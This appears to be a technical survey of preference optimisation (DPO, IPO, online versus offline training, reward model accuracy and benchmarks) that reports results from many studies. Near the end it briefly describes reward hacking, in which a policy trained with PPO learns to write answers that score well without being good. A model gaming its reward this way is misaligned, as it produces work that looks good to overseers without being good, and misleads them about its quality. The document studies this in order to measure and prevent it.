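The policy ranks the pair correctly once δ reaches zero, so the loss must fall to −log σ(βc) or below. The table gives this threshold for a β of 0.1, where the loss starts at 0.693. The last column gives the share of raters who would have to prefer the winner for perfect training to reach the threshold.

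| Reference error c | Loss needed to correct the order | Raters who must prefer the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.644 | 52.5% |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 73.1% |
| 14 nats (the rice pair) | 0.220 | 80.2% |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 99.3% |

The rice pair's loss of 0.40 after training was still well above the 0.22 it needed.

DPO gives no priority to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Suppose the reference model favours the winner by 10 nats on one pair and the loser by 10 nats on another. Both pairs start with the same loss and the same weight in training. If training then shifts each pair by 5 nats towards the winner, both losses fall to 0.474, but the model still favours the loser of the second pair by 5 nats. A training run can therefore reduce its average loss a lot without correcting many rankings.

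To see how often this happens, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each. They checked whether the models ranked 1,000 training pairs correctly before and during training. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily. But at the point of lowest validation loss, where developers would normally stop, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had initially ranked wrongly. Most of the pairs it ranked correctly were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly. Accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting.

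The related method IPO (identity preference optimisation) has a similar limit. For every pair, it aims to raise the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's by the same fixed number of nats. If the reference model favours the loser by more than that number, IPO can reach zero loss on the pair while the loser is still more probable.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is badly suited to training models to rank answer pairs accurately. This matters only if accurate ranking is worth having, and the rankings are based on likelihood, which is a poor measure of an answer's quality.

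### Why longer answers lose

One of the hardest HH-RLHF pairs for Pythia comes from a conversation about VPN services that ends with the user saying he will check a review site. The preferred reply is a long paragraph on comparing services, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher. With β at 0.1, DPO would have to reduce the loss on this pair to about 10^(−20) to reverse the order. After training, the average loss over three runs was 3.05, far above the starting value, so training had widened the gap in favour of the short reply.

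This ranking is weak evidence of which kind of reply the model would write. A model might give long, useful advice 99% of the time and write "You're welcome." 1% of the time. If its advice comes in a trillion equally likely versions, each has a probability of about 10^(−12), so "You're welcome." is about ten billion times as probable as any one of them. The model would then rank the recorded pair incorrectly even though it almost always writes the better kind of reply.

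On AlpacaFarm, length normalisation raised the scores in the table from 40–42% to 50–54%. Length can therefore explain scores below 50%, but something else must keep the normalised scores so close to chance.

### What a model writes and what it endorses

Another way to learn how a model rates an answer is to prompt it to judge the answer. Researchers call a model a generator when it writes an answer and a validator when it judges a supplied one. The generator-validator gap is the inconsistency that can arise between a model's outputs in these two roles.

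*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each kind of disagreement from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model favours Yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but "mammal" is a rather unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of", and 553 other examples in the dataset had likelier continuations. The model answers No when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" is its most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of".

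Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the correlation between generator and validator scores over all candidate answers, including unlikely ones, whereas earlier work had mostly checked whether a model endorsed the answers it was most likely to write. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, Gemma-2-2B's correlation was 76.4 for naming the category a thing belongs to and 58.4 for choosing a synonym that fits a sentence. Part of this agreement arises because both scores tend to be higher for correct answers. Among correct answers alone, the correlations were 54.8 and 32.8.

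Closing the gap doesn't necessarily improve what the model writes. The researchers trained the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator, which raised the correlation on the synonym task from 58.4 to 76.6. But the generator's accuracy at separating good synonyms from bad ones, by placing the good ones among its 100 most likely words, fell from 77.7% to 51.1%.

Stronger models may be better at judging hard answers than at producing them. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three OpenAI models of increasing ability (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert questions. Each model answered the questions and judged the other models' answers without seeing the solutions. Judging accuracy rose faster with model ability than answering accuracy did. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because a model can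 score well at judging by rejecting everything when most answers are wrong.

These results concern prompted judgements, which are separate from the probabilities a model assigns to answers. A model can assign a good answer a low probability and still rate it highly when prompted to judge it.

### Correcting for common wording

Common phrases are more probable than rare ones even when both are correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Both are right, so a good validator should accept both, but a good generator would still produce "heart attack" more often.

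They propose a correction based on an idealised speaker who is unsure which answers are correct. When asked for a correct answer, this speaker only gives answers it believes to be correct, and when asked for an incorrect one, it only gives answers it believes to be incorrect. Let b be the probability it assigns to an answer being correct, and f the probability that it chooses that answer when it believes the answer fits the request. If f is the same for both requests, then

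probability when asked for a correct answer = b · f

probability when asked for an incorrect answer = (1 − b) · f

Dividing the first by the second cancels f and leaves b / (1 − b), the speaker's odds that the answer is correct. The table shows this calculation with invented numbers.

| Answer | b | f | Asked for a correct answer | Asked for an incorrect answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
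| Heart attack | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.570 | 0.030 | 19 |
| Myocardial infarction | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 19 |
| Stroke | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.360 | 0.11 |

By raw probability, the wrong answer "stroke" beats "myocardial infarction" by about two to one. The ratio puts both correct answers far ahead.

A real language model has no such consistent set of beliefs, and f may differ between the two requests. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify this assumption, so they test the correction by experiment. One version of the correction subtracts the answer's log-probability under a prompt that asks for an incorrect answer. Another version, which takes less compute, subtracts the log-probability of the same text with no prompt.

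They measured the result by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Here it is the preference accuracy over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt, so guessing gives 50%. The tasks were following checkable instructions (IFEval), writing Python functions (HumanEval) and naming members of a category (hyponymy).

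| Task and model | Raw likelihood | Corrected with no prompt | Corrected with a request for an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9b-it | 57.5 | 81.0 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval, Gemma-4-31b-it | 65.7 | 72.9 | 71.1 |
| Hyponymy, Gemma-2-9b-it | 66.9 | 77.7 | 81.2 |

The models' weights were the same in every column, so the gains come entirely from how the researchers scored the answers. One IFEval prompt asks for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. Short, generic emails that broke this rule tended to have higher raw likelihoods, and the AUROC for that prompt was 43.1. The no-prompt correction raised it to 85.3.

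Neither correction was better on every task. The paper states that both also brought the generator's scores closer to the validator's on every task, but on HumanEval the correlation fell from 34.1 to 22.4 with the no-prompt correction. The HumanEval test also favoured the method to some extent, because the researchers had put the variable names in the correct programs into capitals to make those programs unlikely. The IFEval test set had only 20 prompts.

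Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to rank answers by the corrected score in the same order as their validator did. The corrected AUROC of Gemma-4-31b-it on HumanEval rose from 72.9 to as much as 94.2. For the newer Qwen-3.5-9B, it rose from 69.3 to 79.6 on IFEval and from 65.7 to 88.9 on HumanEval, though ordinary supervised fine-tuning did better on HumanEval, at 94.1. All these figures measure how well the models ranked a fixed set of answers, most of them from other models. The experiments did not show that the trained models' own most likely answers had improved.

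### Why the policy makes a weaker reward model

DPO's implicit reward resembles a frequency correction because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, which removes much of the effect of length and common wording. One might therefore expect a DPO policy to rank answers about as well as a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward function.

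Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the implicit reward with a separate reward model, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. For each of three preference datasets, they trained both on that dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs from it and on five other datasets. The separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on the held-out pairs and in more than 90% on the other datasets. On those other datasets, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

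Two further tests with Gemma-2B changed the prompts and the answers separately. In one, the researchers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the same kind of prompt but tested on answers from a different model, Llama-3-8B. The implicit reward did worse in both.

One proposed explanation was that a DPO policy ranks answer pairs worse than a separate reward model because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this on a problem where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which only the winner was such a route. The policy's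 implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model, but the policy did not produce a single correct route when asked to write them.

They also proved that this is possible in general. An implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of m while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(m / β). If m = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct route once in 10^12 attempts, the trained policy could rank every pair correctly and still find a correct route only about once in 45 million attempts.

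The explanation that Razin and colleagues support is that the implicit reward depends too heavily on exact wording. Consider the effect of one training step on a new answer. A separate reward model calculates its score from the internal state h that the network reaches after reading the prompt and the answer. If only the scoring layer changes, the new answer's reward changes in proportion to

h_new · (h_w − h_l)

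Answers with similar meanings tend to produce similar internal states in the model, so a new answer becomes more likely when it means roughly the same as the preferred answer, even if the two share no words.

The corresponding formula for the implicit reward compares the two answers token by token. Matching tokens raise the new answer's reward, but different tokens can lower it, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. For example, when training makes "agree" more probable at some point in a sentence, some of the added probability can come from "concur".

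In the simplest case, every answer is one token long and the model's internal states stay fixed during training. Each token's score depends on its own list of numbers, and DPO changes only the lists for tokens in the training pairs. If those pairs include "Yes" and "No" but not "Sure" or "Never", the implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" stay equal throughout training. The policy therefore gets 50% on pairs of unseen tokens, no matter how well it ranks "Yes" above "No". A separate reward model can still rank "Sure" and "Never" correctly if the internal states for those tokens resemble the ones for "Yes" and "No".

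An experiment with longer answers gave a more extreme result. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed and four that disagreed, then used them to train both kinds of reward to prefer agreement, in four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both rewards ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the separate reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Training had made the implicit rewards favor disagreement in almost every paraphrased pair.

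The replies in that experiment were few and artificial, so Razin and colleagues also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They tested them on ordinary held-out answers, on paraphrases, and on French and Spanish translations. The separate reward models were usually more accurate in all these tests, but the implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. This fits the token explanation, since similar internal states give a separate reward model less of an advantage when the subject changes. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that implicit rewards did worse under nearly every change of dataset, but these results suggest that the weakness depends on the kind of change.

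A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), found a similar gap. It gave reward models a prompt and four answers in different styles, only one of which suited the prompt. The models tested included a separate reward model and a DPO policy, both 8-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 3 family. The reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the policy 55.4%. When choosing the best of the four answers, where guessing gives 25%, they were right 39.3% and 31.1% of the time. The two models share the same underlying network, but this comparison is less controlled than one in which both train on the same pairs.

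The difference in ranking can affect later training if developers use the reward to label new answers. Lin and colleagues tested this with a Gemma-2B model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They had the model answer new prompts, ranked the answers with either the separate reward model or the DPO policy's implicit reward, and ran another round of DPO on those rankings. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% at the start. After two such rounds, it was 13.9% with the separate reward model's rankings and 11.1% with the implicit reward's. Even the weaker ranker improved the model's answers a little, although the experiment covered only one small model.

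## How do accuracy and win rate move during training?

In 2024, two groups measured accuracy and win rate during training. Tang and colleagues compared policies trained on recorded pairs with policies trained on fresh samples, and found that the policies that classified more accurately generated worse answers. Chen and colleagues tracked a model through DPO training and found that accuracy and win rate rose together at first, then moved in opposite directions.

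### One loss, two sources of answers

Comparisons of offline DPO with online PPO change both the loss and the source of the answers. Tang and colleagues used IPO for both offline and online training, so only the source differed. The offline policies learned from a fixed dataset. In online training, the policy generated two new answers to each prompt, a preference model selected the preferred answer, and the policy trained on that pair.

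The experiment used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena. For each task, the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model and relabelled every pair with it, treating its labels as the ground truth. They trained offline policies directly on the relabelled pairs. For online training, they first trained a smaller proxy preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's new answers. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters and came from Google's T5X family.

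The gold model also judged the final answers. The opponent was a policy trained online with the gold model's judgments, an advantage that none of the tested policies had.

On all four datasets, win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. At the same KL divergence, online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher. The gap was widest on summarisation and helpfulness. The online policies did better even though the researchers used a single set of training settings for them and tried many learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline ones.

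The order was reversed for accuracy. On the recorded pairs, the offline policies rose from chance to between 60% and 70%, while the online policies stayed just below 50%. Each estimate used 256 pairs, so the margin of error is about six points either way. The online policies' accuracy is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, but the offline policies' lead is too large to be explained by sampling error.

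### Five explanations that fell short

Tang and colleagues tested whether online policies do better simply because they train on a wider variety of answers, which gives them better coverage. They saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as an offline dataset. Training on them in the original order reproduces the online run, because each update receives the same data. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online performance. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but more lowered the win rate considerably. On this evidence, which answers the policy trains on matters less than whether it trains on them at roughly the stage when it would have generated them.

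Another possibility was that the recorded answers were too poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues used fully trained online policies to write both answers in each pair, then trained new offline policies on these much better answers. The new policies improved only slightly on the fine-tuned model they started from. In theory, offline training should have produced a better policy than the one that wrote the data. The researchers suspect the theory fails here because it assumes the dataset covers every possible answer.

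Other datasets separated answer quality from closeness to the starting model. Pairs that included an answer from the starting model worked better than pairs written by an early and a late online policy, although the answers in each pair differed clearly in quality in both datasets. The original pairs, which resembled the starting model's answers, were also hard to beat.

A third possible explanation for the gap was that the offline policies were weak classifiers. The proxy preference models did classify better, with training accuracies of about 70 to 90%, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But if weak classification explained the gap, offline checkpoints with higher accuracy should have had higher win rates, and Tang and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and win rate.

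The loss function might also have caused the gap, since IPO can succeed by making the losing response less likely rather than the winning one more likely. The researchers replaced IPO with Best-of-2, which only fine-tunes the policy on the winner of each pair. The online advantage remained, again except on Chatbot Arena. This time, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage may explain much of the gap under this simpler loss.

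Finally, larger policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but slowly, and the results don't show whether even larger ones would close it.

A separate experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* also suggests that the training data affects win rate. DPO ran for several rounds, with the reference model updated between them. Policies trained on the same answers every round had lower win rates on unfamiliar prompts than policies trained on improved answers each round.

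### A moving set of comparisons

Tang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of online policies to their changing training data. As soon as an online policy learns to favour the better of two answers, it starts to generate different answers, so the next batch contains new comparisons. The policy never trains on one set of pairs for long enough to classify them well. But each update moves probability between answers that the policy is currently likely to generate, so it directly affects quality.

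An offline policy trains on the same pairs throughout and can learn to classify them, but this affects its new answers less directly. The recorded winners became less likely in every type of run, an effect called likelihood displacement. The drop was steepest in offline runs, so offline policies did not improve by writing the recorded winners more often.

Even the online policies could not rank pairs of their own answers better than chance. A perfectly trained policy would rank them correctly if the gold model's preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, so all the trained policies were probably far from optimal.

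When all the policies are plotted together, win rate falls as accuracy rises, but this pattern comes from mixing two training methods. The online policies had low accuracy because their training never aimed at accuracy on a fixed dataset, and they had high win rates because they trained on their own answers. Among the offline policies alone, accuracy had little relationship with win rate. Tang and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that better classification damages generation.

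### Together near the start, then apart

Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during its first pass of DPO training on HH-RLHF. At each checkpoint, they measured likelihood ranking accuracy and had GPT-4 compare 500 of the model's answers with those of the reference model. They also measured how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

Accuracy and win rate were highly correlated while the weights were still close to their starting values. After that, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The validation loss on held-out pairs was still improving at that point, so stopping at its lowest value would have been too late to get the best answers. Chen and colleagues speculate that widening the margin between recorded answers eventually damages writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining.

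A second experiment changed how strongly the reference model influences the loss. It multiplied the reference model's part of the DPO loss by a factor γ, so that the loss on one pair became

−log σ( β [ log( π(w | x) / π(l | x) ) + γ · log( π_ref(l | x) / π_ref(w | x) ) ] )

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, while setting it to 0 removes the reference model from the formula, so the model is trained only to make the winner more likely than the loser. The table applies the formula, with β at 0.1, to the pair about cooked rice, where the reference model gave the loser a log-probability 14 nats higher than the winner's. The third column is the factor that scales the pair's influence on the first update.

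| γ | Loss at the start | Weight at the start | Loss needed to correct the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.220 | 0.20 | 0.059 |

A low γ therefore concentrates training on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, while a high γ gives them little weight and makes their order harder to correct. For a pair that the reference model ranks correctly by 14 nats, the starting weights are reversed, with 0.20 at γ = 0 and 0.80 at γ = 2.

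Chen and colleagues trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2 and compared the best model for each. At values of 1.25 and above, accuracy and win rate rose or fell together as γ changed, but at lower values they did not reliably do so. The two scores again rose together in the models whose weights had changed least.

This evidence comes from one model trained on one dataset, and each win rate, measured on a sample of 500 answers, has a margin of error of about four points. The evidence is stronger for the claim that accuracy and win rate can diverge than for any estimate of when they will.

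### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Tang and colleagues measured implicit reward accuracy, while Chen and colleagues measured likelihood ranking accuracy. These measures can give different results, as they do on the rice pair.

The two accuracy measures also start at different points. Implicit reward accuracy starts close to 50%, while likelihood ranking accuracy starts at the reference model's score. The original Pythia 2.8B ranked 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly. A score of 48% would therefore suggest no progress on the recorded pairs if it measured implicit reward accuracy, but could be a small gain if it measured ranking accuracy.

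The two studies' overall patterns are easier to reconcile than their numbers. Suppose that at five checkpoints in a training run, accuracy is 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70%, while win rate is 50, 58, 62, 58 and 50%. The correlation over the whole run is zero, although the two scores rise together in the first half and move apart in the second. The weak correlation that Tang and colleagues found among offline policies could contain a pattern like the one Chen and colleagues saw, but the studies used different measures, so this is hard to confirm.

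### Why online training helps

Tang and colleagues attributed the online advantage to the policy's own samples. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, object that these samples contain no new human judgements. A reward model trained on the original pairs labels them, so online training can't use more information about people's preferences than offline training does. Swamy and colleagues also proved that both methods reach the same policy under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model that can express exactly the same rewards as the policy.

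In experiments with Pythia models trained to summarise text, there was still a gap between online and offline training. Both methods used DPO, and the policies and reward models started from the same checkpoint. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. GPT-4o preferred the online policies' summaries to the offline policies' summaries. A round of online training even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

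Both methods had the same number of updates, so that could not explain the gap. Online training also did not seem to depend on having more examples, since nearly tripling the training set with additional prompts barely raised the win rate.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches for a policy that does well under that rule. Offline training has to find a good policy directly from the same data, among many more possibilities. If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is no simpler than writing.

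They tried two such tasks. In the first, summaries had only two words, and online training raised the win rate by at most about one point. In the second, they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the same order. A model that can predict this score accurately must in effect know the reference summary, and could then write it. Online training gave no improvement here. Another pass through the offline policy's data raised the score slightly, so that policy still had room to improve.

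Both results fit the explanation, but the tests also changed other things. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve, and GPT-4o wrote the pairs for that task. Swamy and colleagues also use the difficulty of writing to explain why policies classify held-out pairs less accurately than separate reward models do, but a later Hamiltonian cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues counts against that part of their account. That experiment leaves open whether a simple reward model makes it easier to find a good policy.

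### Later tests of the online advantage

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) repeated the comparison with Pythia models and a gold reward model built from Mistral 7B. Its online method, iterative DPO, trains a separate preference model on the original pairs and uses it to label the policy's own answers in three rounds.

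They also tested an offline method, DP3O, that uses the preference model without generating new answers. The policy learns partly from the preference model's estimated probability that each recorded winner is better, instead of treating that winner as certain. The table gives average win rates for Pythia 2.8B against the fine-tuned starting model and the preferred answers in the dataset. The researchers also repeated the training with some labels randomly reversed.

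| Method | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, iterative DPO's final win rate was more than nine points higher than offline DPO's, although it was well behind after the first round, at 41.2%. DP3O closed about half of the gap without any fresh samples, so the separate preference model must account for part of the online advantage, as Zhang and colleagues argue. They describe DP3O's performance as comparable to that of iterative DPO, but its win rate was almost five points lower. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO.

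With 45% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO did far worse than offline training. Its policy beat its starting model 24.4% of the time after one round and only 16.8% after three. Generating new answers did not help when the model labelling them had been trained on mislabelled data.

DP3O also ranked pairs more accurately than DPO. Better labels improved both ranking accuracy and writing quality, which is further reason not to treat the two as a trade-off.

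*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) compared online and offline training on larger models, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Online training did better at both sizes and with both loss functions. But these online policies had access to the judge, a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 reward model whose preferences the researchers had defined as the truth. Tang and colleagues gave their online policies only a proxy trained on the recorded pairs. The Llama results show that an online advantage can persist at 70 billion parameters when the reward is correct. The paper cautions that online training is not necessarily better when developers have only human-labelled pairs and must train a new reward model from them.

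### When accuracy is worth watching

During offline training, accuracy is a useful check that the policy is learning from its pairs. If implicit reward accuracy stays near 50%, that suggests the policy is not learning from them. If it falls far below 50% on the training pairs, the labels may have been swapped. In online training, accuracy on old pairs is less useful as a check, since the policies with the best answers in the T5X experiments scored just under 50%.

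Rising accuracy can also accompany better answers. In *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of language models, accuracy and the reward margin increased during two stages of DPO that prepared a model for reinforcement learning. The final checkpoint earned higher rewards on held-out tasks than the starting model at every number of attempts tested, including one. This comparison covers only the start and the end, so a checkpoint in between could have been better still.

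Developers can't tell when to stop training from accuracy alone. Chen and colleagues did not establish how far a model can move from the reference model before win rate starts to fall, and suggested this as future work. Developers therefore need to sample and judge answers at intervals during training, and can use accuracy and distance from the reference model to interpret the results.

*Icon²* (2025) treats a rapid approach to 100% accuracy as a common sign that a model has found a superficial cue, such as a difference in style. The paper compared two ways of making a model generate its own preference pairs. When opposing system prompts produced the two answers, Qwen2's accuracy during DPO reached 83% at step 50 and 99% at step 150. With the paper's own method, which controls the model's internal states, accuracy was 54% and 76% at the same steps, and 85% at step 600. However, accuracy can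 also rise quickly because the pairs are easy, so a fast rise is a reason to inspect the data and the model's answers but doesn't prove that the model found a shortcut.

The preferred answer's implicit reward is also worth monitoring. It is negative whenever training has made that answer less likely. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO configurations on tau2-bench, which has models use tools to handle customer requests. One configuration's score on banking tasks fell to 0.01, and another caused severe forgetting on airline and retail tasks. A positive reward for the preferred answers was a better guide to choosing checkpoints than accuracy or margin.

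That rule may suit tool use better than open-ended writing. A tool call often has to be exactly right, so making a correct one less likely is usually harmful. A good summary can be worded in many ways, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments, even the online policies that wrote the best answers became less likely to produce the recorded winners.

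## Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Developers preparing for RLHF usually have several reward models to choose from. The best way to compare them is to train a policy with each one and judge the policies' answers, but this takes a lot of time and computing power. Developers therefore often choose by accuracy on a benchmark, which is much quicker to measure. According to Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on an average 8-billion-parameter reward model.

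More accurate reward models train better policies only up to a point. A reward model with very low accuracy usually trains a bad policy, but among reasonably accurate ones, the benchmark ranking only weakly predicts which will train the best policy.

Much of the evidence consists of correlations. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that accuracy and policy quality lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it equals 1 when the more accurate of any two reward models trains the better policy.

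### A controlled test with flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each so that the models differed only in label quality. They then optimised the same starting policy against each reward model. Nobody can query people's true preferences directly, so they used each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs.

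For each pair, they measured how often the proxy ranked RewardBench answers in the same order as the gold model. They compared this accuracy with the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivered:

(gold score after optimising for the proxy − gold score at the start) / (gold score after optimising for the gold model − gold score at the start)

If optimising for the gold model raises the gold score from 1 to 3, and optimising for the proxy raises it from 1 to 2.5, the proxy achieves 75% of the possible improvement.

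They optimised the policy with best-of-N sampling and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, whereas PPO updates them.

Accuracy had a Spearman correlation with the outcome of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO, and a Pearson correlation of 0.75 and 0.64. Based on the squared Pearson correlations, a straight-line fit on accuracy would explain 56% of the variation in outcomes for best-of-N and 41% for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could train policies of quite different quality.

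Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a proxy's score were simply the gold score plus random noise, with both following a normal distribution. Optimising for such a proxy still improves the true score, but by less than the proxy score suggests. If a is the proxy's accuracy, their equations simplify to

share of the proxy's gain that is real = sin²[ π (a − 0.5) ]

where π is the number 3.14 rather than the policy. The share is about 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. Small gains in accuracy would therefore matter a great deal, and two proxies with the same accuracy would do equally well.

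The results didn't match this prediction. With one reward model as the gold standard, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-N selected from more answers. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all proxies, even though some of the accuracies were similar. Proxy errors must therefore do more than add random noise.

These correlations are a limited guide to practice. The 90 pairs reuse the same ten reward models, so they contain much less information than 90 separate experiments would. Random label flips may also be a milder error than a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers. And the PPO runs had no KL penalty, which most developers would use.

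### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

Malik and colleagues found an even stronger correlation for best-of-N with a much larger set of reward models. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they selected.

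The high correlation depends partly on using a fairly weak model to write the answers. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but more of those models' 16 answers were correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less. A developer with a strong policy may therefore gain less from a more accurate reward model than the correlation suggests.

Best-of-N is similar to an accuracy benchmark, since in both a reward model chooses among existing answers. It is harder than ranking pairs, though, because the model has to score the best answer above all the others, and the Tulu 3 reward model was much less accurate at it in Zhou and Li's RMGAP benchmark.

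Best-of-N also limits how far the selected answers can drift from the policy's usual ones. Wen and colleagues use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for the KL divergence, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 answers. PPO has no built-in limit. Each update changes which answers the policy writes, and the reward model then scores the new ones. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of answer, PPO can make that kind increasingly common, whereas best-of-N can select it only if the starting policy already writes it.

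Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe reward models that performed alike under best-of-N but not under PPO. They trained three 3-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, a dataset where several people judged each pair of answers. One model learned from the share of people who preferred each answer, and another from the majority vote alone. The third also learned from the shares, but predicted both an average score for each answer and how much people's opinions of it would vary.

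Fang and colleagues used these three reward models to improve a policy with 1 billion parameters, and scored its answers with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. All three did about equally well under best-of-N. Under PPO, the policies trained with the majority-vote model and the model that predicted variation quickly got worse, which a best-of-N test would not have revealed. The researchers attribute this decline to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to write answers that score well without being good.

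### Where higher scores stop helping

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. The starting policy was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. A version its developers trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The table groups the reward models by their relation to the policy. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

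| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu 3 family, trained on similar prompts to PPO | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three from the Tulu 3 family, trained on flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu 3 family, trained only on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

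In the first row, the benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the policies' scores after PPO differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, near the bottom of this group. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training configurations for each reward model. This may have hidden some differences, because a reward model that works well only briefly, or only with carefully chosen settings, would still look good.

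The reward models in the third row have the highest benchmark scores and the best results under best-of-N, but they barely improved the policy under PPO. They came from a different post-trained model than the policy did, though both models descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse than the first group, but by less.

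Malik and colleagues don't establish why a reward model's origin matters so much. They found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on, compared with how other reward models rank the same answers, but it is unclear whether this preference contributes to the drop under PPO.

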